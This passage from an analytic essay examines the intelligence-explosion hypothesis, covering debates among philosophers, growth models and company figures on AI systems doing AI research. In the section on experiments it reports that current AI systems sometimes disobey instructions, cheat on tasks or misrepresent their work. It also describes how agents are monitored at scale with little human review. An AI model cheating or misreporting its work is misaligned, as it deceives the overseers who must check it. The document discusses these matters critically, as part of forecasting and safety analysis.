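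The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized the phrase "absent defeaters" on the website IEET. He reported that when Chalmers was asked at a talk what he meant by defeaters, Chalmers listed more or less anything that people or nature could put in the way. Pigliucci argued that without an analysis of defeaters, the argument amounts to the claim that something is true unless something else proves it false. Chalmers does analyze defeaters in the published paper, where he explicitly refuses to define a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because this would make his conclusion nearly trivial.

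Part of Pigliucci's complaint still holds for shortages. Chalmers admits that one can describe a lack of resources either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the system never had the capacity, and he says the choice matters little for his purposes. But it matters a good deal for predicting whether a singularity will happen. If chips or electricity run out after ten generations, Chalmers can count the shortage as a defeater, so his premises remain true and his argument could be sound even though no superintelligence appears and the forecast is wrong.

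### What the commentators disputed

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the paper. By Chalmers's count, about fifteen supported the idea of a singularity or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected it outright. Only three of those seven dealt with his premises in detail.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of the mild sceptics, objected in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012) that the argument proves "both too much and too little". He said it proves too much because, if the reasoning worked, the singularity would already exist. Prinz drew on Bostrom's simulation argument, which starts from the idea that superintelligent beings could run enormous numbers of simulated worlds. Simulated people would then greatly outnumber all others, so if a singularity is likely, we are probably simulated ourselves and our creators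 have already had one. Prinz added that these creators would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them.

Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument but rejects its last step. Superintelligent beings might run millions of simulations at once without watching them and collect the statistics afterwards, as scientists do now. They might also have reliable ways to stop anything from leaking out. If they did destroy us, that would be a defeater, which his conclusion allows for. Prinz's charge also does not address the proportionality thesis. It gives anyone who finds the argument's consequences absurd a reason to think that something in the argument must be wrong, but it does not identify the false premise.

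McDermott came closer to the central issue by pointing out that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series approaches a limit, as in the lower rows of the table above. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each generation in his series must surpass its creator by at least a fixed amount. His answer is logically correct, but it leaves open whether such a series of machines can exist, which was McDermott's real doubt. Chalmers acknowledged that he had no decisive argument that superintelligence is possible.

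The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers cannot create machines of a more powerful computational class, and concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that a single class may contain mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, so it could also contain something much more intelligent than Einstein. According to Uziel Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the symposium, the engineer Igor Aleksander thought that designing a machine that designs as well as its makers is much harder than Chalmers supposes, and that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design.

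Hanson made the opposite complaint, that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting. Scores on intelligence tests have risen by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so he thought superintelligence would emerge anyway, given enough time. Chalmers calculated that this rate would add 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people more intelligent than anyone now alive, but nothing like the gap between a person and a mouse.

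Chalmers also offered a fallback argument based on speed and numbers. Even if machines could never think much better than people, a machine that did in a second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be many levels beyond us. Chalmers gives up some of his original argument here, since he had earlier stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence. The fallback may still be enough for reach, which is about what AI can do.

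He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on it.

### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question in a form that makes room for diminishing returns from the start. Thorstad gives his equation as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

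Optimization power is the design effort spent on improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. An explosion requires high optimization power and low recalcitrance over a sustained period.

If the system does its own design work, the effort going into that work rises with its intelligence. Bostrom assumes that a system twice as intelligent contributes twice as much effort. If resistance to improvement stays constant, its intelligence then grows exponentially. To get a finite-time singularity, Bostrom also assumes that resistance halves each time intelligence doubles.

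He gets this second assumption from history. Suppose that AI doubles in capacity every 18 months while human designers put in a constant effort. A doubling adds more each time, so if the effort has not changed, each unit of improvement must have become easier. Now let the machine join in, starting with a contribution equal to that of its human designers. If I is its intelligence, with a starting value of 1, the equation becomes

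rate of change in I = k × (1 + I) × I

where the 1 stands for the humans' constant effort, the I in brackets for the machine's own, and the last I for the falling resistance. The constant k sets the earlier pace of one doubling in 18 months. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18.

The result is extremely sensitive to resistance. Keeping everything else the same, including the initial speed, and changing only how resistance behaves gives:

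| Resistance to improvement | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Halves when intelligence doubles | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | About 13.5 years |
| Doubles when intelligence doubles | 15.4 months | Over 2,100 years |

In the slowest case, the first doubling takes only about twice as long as in the fastest, but the thousandfold rise takes more than a thousand times as long. An observer with only a rough measure of intelligence could hardly tell from the first doubling which of the three cases was occurring.

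Thorstad rejects both parts of the historical claim. The 18-month doubling is roughly the combined pace of improvement in computer hardware and software, and he denies that intelligence has grown in proportion to hardware. The effort was not constant either, since semiconductor research grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that the record shows rising resistance, which would not produce even exponential growth in Bostrom's equation.

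Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low resistance. Engineers might quickly simplify the first brain emulation, or train a system on everything in the Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason why they should continue all the way to superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has benefited from it only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight in software might be enough. Thorstad replies that this merely restates the hope that an explosion is possible, without evidence that such an insight exists.

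### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad mainly challenges these growth assumptions, taking up the question that Chalmers's commentators had neglected. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt that its intelligence would then grow as fast as the singularity hypothesis requires.

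He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, and he includes claims of sustained growth at an exponential or faster rate. How much evidence is needed depends on the version of the hypothesis. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence would take between minutes and years, and the faster end of that range certainly needs strong evidence. Chalmers allows decades. A hundredfold increase over 30 years requires growth of about 17 per cent a year, which is fast but less outlandish.

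The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked: the easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. Cleverer fishers would face the same shortage. He concedes that AI would be better than people at one part of the problem, keeping track of a growing stock of knowledge. But even a small decline in research productivity becomes a large one over many rounds of self-improvement. In the table of gains above, a decline of 1 per cent per generation still allows a 17,000-fold rise, while a decline of 10 per cent limits the rise to 2.65-fold. So Thorstad is right that small declines add up, but whether they stop the process before superintelligence depends on their size.

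Thorstad notes that many defenders of the hypothesis, including Roodman, already build falling research productivity into their models. An explosion could still occur because a growing population of AI researchers may increase research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. Assessing the objection therefore requires comparing these two rates. Thorstad presents it as one of several grounds for doubt, not as proof that an explosion is impossible.

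Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Self-improvement includes steps like mining materials, building factories and generating power. Thorstad thinks AI could speed up many of these, but doubts it could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight.

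Physical constraints come fourth, and Thorstad illustrates them with Moore's law. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, denser circuits risk overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but he thinks the human brain is nowhere near them. The two positions are compatible, because growth can slow down each time one technology is exhausted and engineers have to find another, even if the final limit is very high.

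Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If that holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require resources to grow faster than exponentially.

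Thorstad makes two further criticisms of Chalmers's Turing example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is not evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, it depends on treating intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" does not fix the example, because it is unclear that Turing's machines could design anything. Both criticisms seem right. They remove the only evidence for the proportionality thesis, but they do not show that it is false.

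The debate among philosophers has since drawn more on data. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft reply to sceptics including Thorstad, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using a new mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning.

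The model assumes that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers, and the disagreement is now about how much those extra researchers would add. A reader of the draft objected that every human researcher brings new ideas, training and background, while copies of an AI system are identical. The reply was a thought experiment about copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. Her copies would begin with identical ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems. A company that hires people instead soon runs out of engineers as good as Ava and has to take weaker ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected diminishing returns for many, because a large software company staffed entirely by Avas would entrench her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Neither side had measurements of what large teams of copied researchers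 achieve, which probably depends on how easily the work divides into separate tasks.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Proportionality, resistance and diminishing returns make sense only if intelligence is a quantity. There is reason to doubt this, because people disagree about what to measure, and even if they agreed, they would still need a way to assign numbers to it.

Some treat intelligence as the range of tasks a system can do. The AI researcher François Chollet instead treats it as efficiency in learning new skills, so a system that needs a million examples is less intelligent than one that needs ten, even if both end up equally good. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is the usual argument for a single general intelligence. Machines designed differently from human minds may not show the same pattern. The philosopher Daniel Dennett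 objected to Chalmers that people's own point of view will distort any measure they devise. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter.

The problem of assigning numbers gets less attention, and it affects both sides of the debate. Ord illustrates it with Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess. The gap between two players' ratings reflects the logarithm of the odds that one will beat the other, so a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead to about 100 to 1. If a chess program gains 400 points every decade, its progress is linear in Elo but exponential in its odds against a fixed opponent, which rise tenfold every decade.

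This weakens Thorstad's last argument, because he cites Elo ratings in chess and Go as examples of merely linear gains. Those gains would be exponential too if they were measured by the odds of winning. But his opponents cannot choose the scale that suits them, because nothing in chess makes one scale the true measure of skill.

The proportionality thesis has the same problem. Suppose each machine in a series is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. On a logarithmic scale, each machine adds the same number of points, so the percentage gains shrink. If the first gain is 10 per cent on the new scale, the next two are 9.1 and 8.3 per cent. The same machines therefore show proportionate gains on one scale and diminishing returns on the other. Chalmers recognised that such a rescaling would almost certainly defeat his argument, and he asked for a measure that fits people's intuitive sense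 of intelligence. Intuition is probably not precise enough to choose between the two scales. His version with G and H has the same problem, because it also compares ratios of G.

Some claims remain true when the scale changes. Ord points out that if a quantity grows without limit, its logarithm does too, so a finite-time singularity on one scale is also a singularity on the other. But a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not. It is therefore safer to ask whether and when the machines will reach a particular ability than whether their intelligence is growing exponentially.

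Even a rise to infinity can be an artefact of the scale used to measure it. Ord considers a system's mean time between failures, the average time it works before making a mistake. If its tasks are of equal length, it fails once in ten tasks at 90 per cent reliability, once in a hundred at 99 per cent, and once in a thousand at 99.9 per cent. At 100 per cent it never fails, so the time between failures is infinite. If reliability reached 100 per cent on a definite date, a graph of the time between failures would rise to infinity at that date, but a graph of reliability would only rise to 100 per cent. Ord compares this to black holes, where one apparent singularity in the equations turned out to depend only on the coordinates physicists had used.

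Ord thinks a widely used measure of AI progress partly shares this property. The research organisation METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half of the time. Ord argues that a system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of tasks in METR's test with perfect reliability, whatever their length. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

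Several recent models avoid the difficulty of defining intelligence by measuring efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do. Ord notes that such a model describes an explosion of labour. Chalmers's questions about correlation include whether greater intelligence follows. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord warns that performance may level off on problems without such a check, so even a system with unlimited computing power might not surpass people at everything.

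## How much AI research AI systems now do

A few years ago, people wrote the code for new AI systems, ran the experiments and chose which problems to work on. AI systems now do enough of this work that companies publish figures on it, so the automation step can be compared with data. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. Both companies sell the systems they are measuring, and outsiders have had little chance to check the results.

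### Four kinds of self-improvement

An AI agent consists of a trained model and the software around it, which lets the model run programs and work through a task in many steps. This software is the easiest part for an agent to improve. The agent can rewrite its standing instructions, build a new tool or find a better way to divide up a job. These changes leave the model the same, so the agent is only making better use of abilities the model already has.

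An agent can also improve how models are trained, for instance by writing faster training code or better practice problems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put a system improved in this way back to work on research almost at once. Their group includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Training is still a slow part of the cycle, since a large run can take three months or more. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but it is unclear how far this can go.

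Building a successor is a much larger job. Someone has to decide what the new model should be good at, assemble the data, write the code, keep the training going when something breaks and judge whether the result is better. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and writes that "we are not there yet". Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). The statements are compatible because Amodei was using the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation, which does not require it to work alone.

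AI can also help design the chips it runs on. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing the next chips, but new hardware usually takes years to manufacture. The recent measurements are about software.

### From assistance to full automation

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI has taken over a task. It divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and rated each one.

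| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People |
| 1 | Marginal | People, who occasionally use AI to look something up or polish a text |
| 2 | Assists | People, with AI speeding up parts of the task |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and people make the decisions |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
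| 5 | Autonomous | AI, with little or no human involvement |

Levels 1 and 2 are assistance, and levels 3 and 4 are supervised automation. The automation step requires level 5 for at least every task that progress depends on.

Level 4 covers very different amounts of supervision. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". A researcher who checks every result and one who approves whatever the agent produces both count as supervisors, but only the first would catch mistakes. How close level 4 is to full automation therefore depends on how often the supervisor corrects something important.

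### Writing code

AI systems now do more of the coding than of any other part of AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar statements from OpenAI (80 per cent of its code) and Google (75 per cent of new code).

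These percentages cover only the writing of code, which is one part of a programmer's job. Compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions, have generated almost all machine code for decades, and programmers still have plenty of work. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

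How often an agent finishes a job without help is a more informative measure. Anthropic measured this for its most open-ended tasks, where the engineer is not sure what an answer would look like. Claude's success rate on them rose from 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take a person two to three days.

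The main weakness of this measure is that another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month, but a 50-point rise is probably too large for those changes to explain fully.

Code that works may still be hard for the next engineer to understand. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, although not all agreed. The greater difficulty now is reading it all. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused failures of its website.

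Bodkin and colleagues looked at leading open-source AI projects, whose records are public. The projects were producing more code, and human reviewers were writing fewer comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume is overwhelming the reviewers, though better code would also need fewer comments.

### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect a similar speedup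 in real training. The models can still be compared with each other because they all started from the same code.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a whole research project, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the tests and shared their findings. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week, and the agents reached 97 per cent.

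The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. The result shows that a company can buy a great deal of competent experimental work at that price. It doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person, because the agents put in ten times as many hours as the two researchers, assuming the researchers worked 40-hour weeks. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and the scoring method, and that the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. So some of the gain may have come from fitting the particular test.

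OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a broader claim. The company announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under that definition, a person still has to specify the task.

Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out uncertain cases. It could count a task as a success even if a researcher had rescued the agent halfway through, whereas Anthropic counted only sessions that needed no correction, so the two companies' success rates are not comparable.

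Changes in what researchers do without being asked may be better evidence than a classifier's output. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel where people answered them.

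Chan and colleagues collect evidence of both the abilities and the limits of AI systems in AI research. An automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are generally easier to get into than the conferences that host them, so the paper was roughly at the standard of a promising student's work. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Current systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. These are serious faults in a researcher because someone else then has to check the work.

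### Choosing what to investigate

The least automated part of AI research is deciding which questions are worth asking, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Researchers often call this ability "taste".

Anthropic tested how well AI systems do one small part of AI research, choosing the next step in an investigation. In sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, it found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The judge preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and the one from the best model of April 2026 in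 64 per cent.

Anthropic selected the 129 cases because the researchers had chosen badly in all of them. As a check, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both results hold generally, Claude would beat the researcher in half of all decisions only if the researcher chose badly in more than two thirds of them. With so few cases, each of the main percentages is uncertain by eight or nine points either way, so chance may account for part of the rise from 51 to 64 per cent.

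Another problem is that the judge had the outcome of the person's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody had tried and which might have led to a different dead end. Anthropic describes the result as an early signal, which seems right. It suggests that a model can often help a researcher who is going wrong, but that is far short of running a research programme.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort its coding agents' text by type of work, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August 2026. This measure probably understates the importance of the agents' planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

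Coding, experiments and the choice of problems might be automated years apart because they differ in how quickly and clearly results can be judged. Tests can often check a program within minutes, so developers can let a model make huge numbers of attempts and train it on the ones that succeed. An experiment with a fixed goal also produces a score, but it uses computing power and may run for weeks. A research direction can take months or years to prove right or wrong, and nobody learns what would have happened if the team had chosen another. Ord's warning about problems that a computer cannot check applies most strongly to choosing a research direction.

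Anthropic replies that taste may matter less than people think. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. The company adds that AI may eventually acquire taste, just as it learned to explain why a joke is funny.

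The first part of this reply describes a laboratory in which people still choose the direction and AI does nearly everything else, so it does not support the automation step. Such a laboratory could be very productive, but it would still depend on its human researchers, who might even become more important. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue, so someone has to choose among them. OpenAI likewise expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. The second part does support full automation, but as a prediction, and the test of next steps is the main evidence for it so far.

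### How much faster researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, to exclude extra work that AI had made worthwhile. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

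Randomized experiments avoid this problem because they measure performance with and without AI. Bodkin and colleagues describe one by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and, on average, did not work significantly faster. Learning a new library is very different from working on a familiar system with the newest agents, so this result does not refute the Anthropic poll, but it is a reason not to assume that a gain on one kind of task applies to all of them.

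The companies' records of activity are more objective but harder to interpret. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. As recently as May, they had worked less in total than the human staff. At the prices outside customers pay, the median user among its researchers was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000 worth. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

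The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company had far more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI says its agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these figures.

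Tom's Hardware similarly criticizes Anthropic's June report for not breaking down how much recent progress came from AI itself and how much from computing power, data and human researchers. Without this breakdown, readers can't tell how much faster AI is improving, even if the figure for each researcher's output is accurate. Researchers who produce four times as much code won't necessarily find four times as many good algorithms, especially if all the new experiments compete for the same chips.

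### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using Epoch AI's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main results. In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work (level 4), up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the measured work reached level 5.

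*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic made the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

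This index covers far more of the work than a count of lines of code, but it has weaknesses. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Written records may also leave out research done in conversation or in someone's head, which probably includes many decisions about what to do next. If so, the index would overstate AI's share.

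The underlying change may have been less abrupt than the rise from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months suggests. The index counts how many tasks have reached a given level, and more than 90 per cent of the work is now at level 3 or above. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a large share of them up to it at once. Many tasks could likewise be close to level 5 now, so the zero there may not be very reassuring.

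Each agent already gets little human attention. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of them. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour. Researchers also see the results of the work they request, but at this scale people cannot follow most of what the agents do.

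Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. These evaluators could check the ratings independently by repeating them with human judges and comparing the results.

### What would show that people are no longer needed

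Current evidence suggests that AI systems do most of the coding and much of the experimental work at the leading companies, while people supervise them and choose the direction. AI research has not yet reached the automation step in the argument, and it would be useful to know in advance what would count as reaching it.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a test from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which an AI system passes if it can make a better version of itself completely autonomously when told to. The test captures the idea of self-improvement, but a system could pass it without doing any research. It could use the same methods to train a slightly larger version of itself, which would probably be better.

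Cunningham and colleagues propose a stricter standard called automatability. AI research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. Research can be automatable before it is actually automated, because a company may keep its human researchers if it is cautious, legally required to or slow to change. The automation step is a claim about what AI systems can do, so automatability is the better test of it.

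Anthropic's index measures actual use, so it could understate or overstate what AI can do. It might stay well below 100 per cent even after AI can do everything. It might also rise before AI is as good as people, if the company accepts somewhat worse work because it is cheap and fast.

The most direct test would be for a company to give a team of researchers and a group of agents equal budgets, let each choose its own projects for six months, and measure how much each raised algorithmic efficiency. The human team would need the ordinary AI tools of a year or two earlier, or it would be unrealistically slow. Anthropic's project on weak supervisors had some of these features, but people chose the problem, and that choice is the part that most needs testing for this step of the argument.

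Without such an experiment, companies could still publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues ask for. But someone would still have to decide who deserves the credit when a researcher suggests a direction and an agent finds the answer.

Some researchers doubt that any single threshold will work. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI raises a similar problem with its own list of tasks, which describes how people do AI research today. Agents that can communicate in other ways may never need to write a memo summarising their findings, so that task could remain unautomated forever without slowing progress. AI might also make progress in ways that do not resemble current human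 research, which the list would miss.

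## Whether self-improvement can sustain itself

If AI systems could do all the research at a leading AI company, progress would probably jump at first, because the company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. For self-improvement to sustain itself, progress would then have to keep accelerating even if the company bought no more chips. Better algorithms would let the same chips do the work of more researchers, but finding them would use up the easier discoveries. Progress would keep accelerating only if the first effect outweighed the second.

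### The standard model of research

Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency:

rate of change of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it increases progress by only 41 per cent, because many researchers work on the same ideas.

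The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed research staff improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles. So when people do the research and β is above zero, efficiency growth slows unless the research staff keeps expanding.

Now let AI systems replace the people. As in the models that Ord describes, research effort becomes K × A, where K is the compute available to run the AI researchers. Putting this in place of R gives

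rate of change of A = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, δ × K^λ is constant, so the outcome depends on the exponent of A. Automation adds λ to this exponent because better algorithms now enlarge the research workforce.

If the power is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. If it is higher, the percentage rises, and if it is lower, the percentage falls. Each doubling takes 2^(1−power) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long at a power of 1.2 and 1.15 times as long at 0.8. The difference looks small at first but builds up. If the first doubling takes a year:

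| Power of A | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten (a thousandfold rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 20 years |

At a power of 1.2, infinitely many doublings occur within about 7.7 years, so the equation describes a finite-time singularity. At a power of 0.8, progress never stops but keeps slowing down.

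Automation could still have a huge effect at a power below 1. Suppose AI took over research and made it five times as fast overnight. At a power of 0.8, efficiency would have to rise about 3,000-fold before the growth rate fell back to its original level. This one-off gain would gradually wear off instead of compounding, but people living through it might not notice the difference for a long time.

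### What research has returned so far

The power is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β without measuring λ or β separately. Growth stays steady only if the gain from extra effort (λ times the growth rate of effort) offsets the loss from harder ideas (β times the growth rate of efficiency), so during steady growth λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. If it is 2, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort. Under full automation, progress compounds if the return is above 1.

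Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues assembled the best-known evidence on falling research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Moore's law kept a roughly constant pace for decades, but only because research on semiconductors grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Each unit of research in 2014 therefore achieved about an eighteenth of what it had in 1971. Thorstad uses the eighteenfold figure against Bostrom.

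The return on research effort was high, even though this looks like a strong case against compounding. If chips doubled in density every two years, they went through about 21 doublings in that time, while an eighteenfold rise in effort is only about four. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded roughly five doublings of density. Progress would easily have accelerated if denser chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip researchers, but the researchers were people, and their number did not grow automatically with chip density.

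Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms also find too little feedback for acceleration while the workforce stays fixed. They cite a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. But Eth and Davidson conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research. Both findings can be true in the model, because a fixed workforce gives a power of 1−β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, and automation adds λ to that power.

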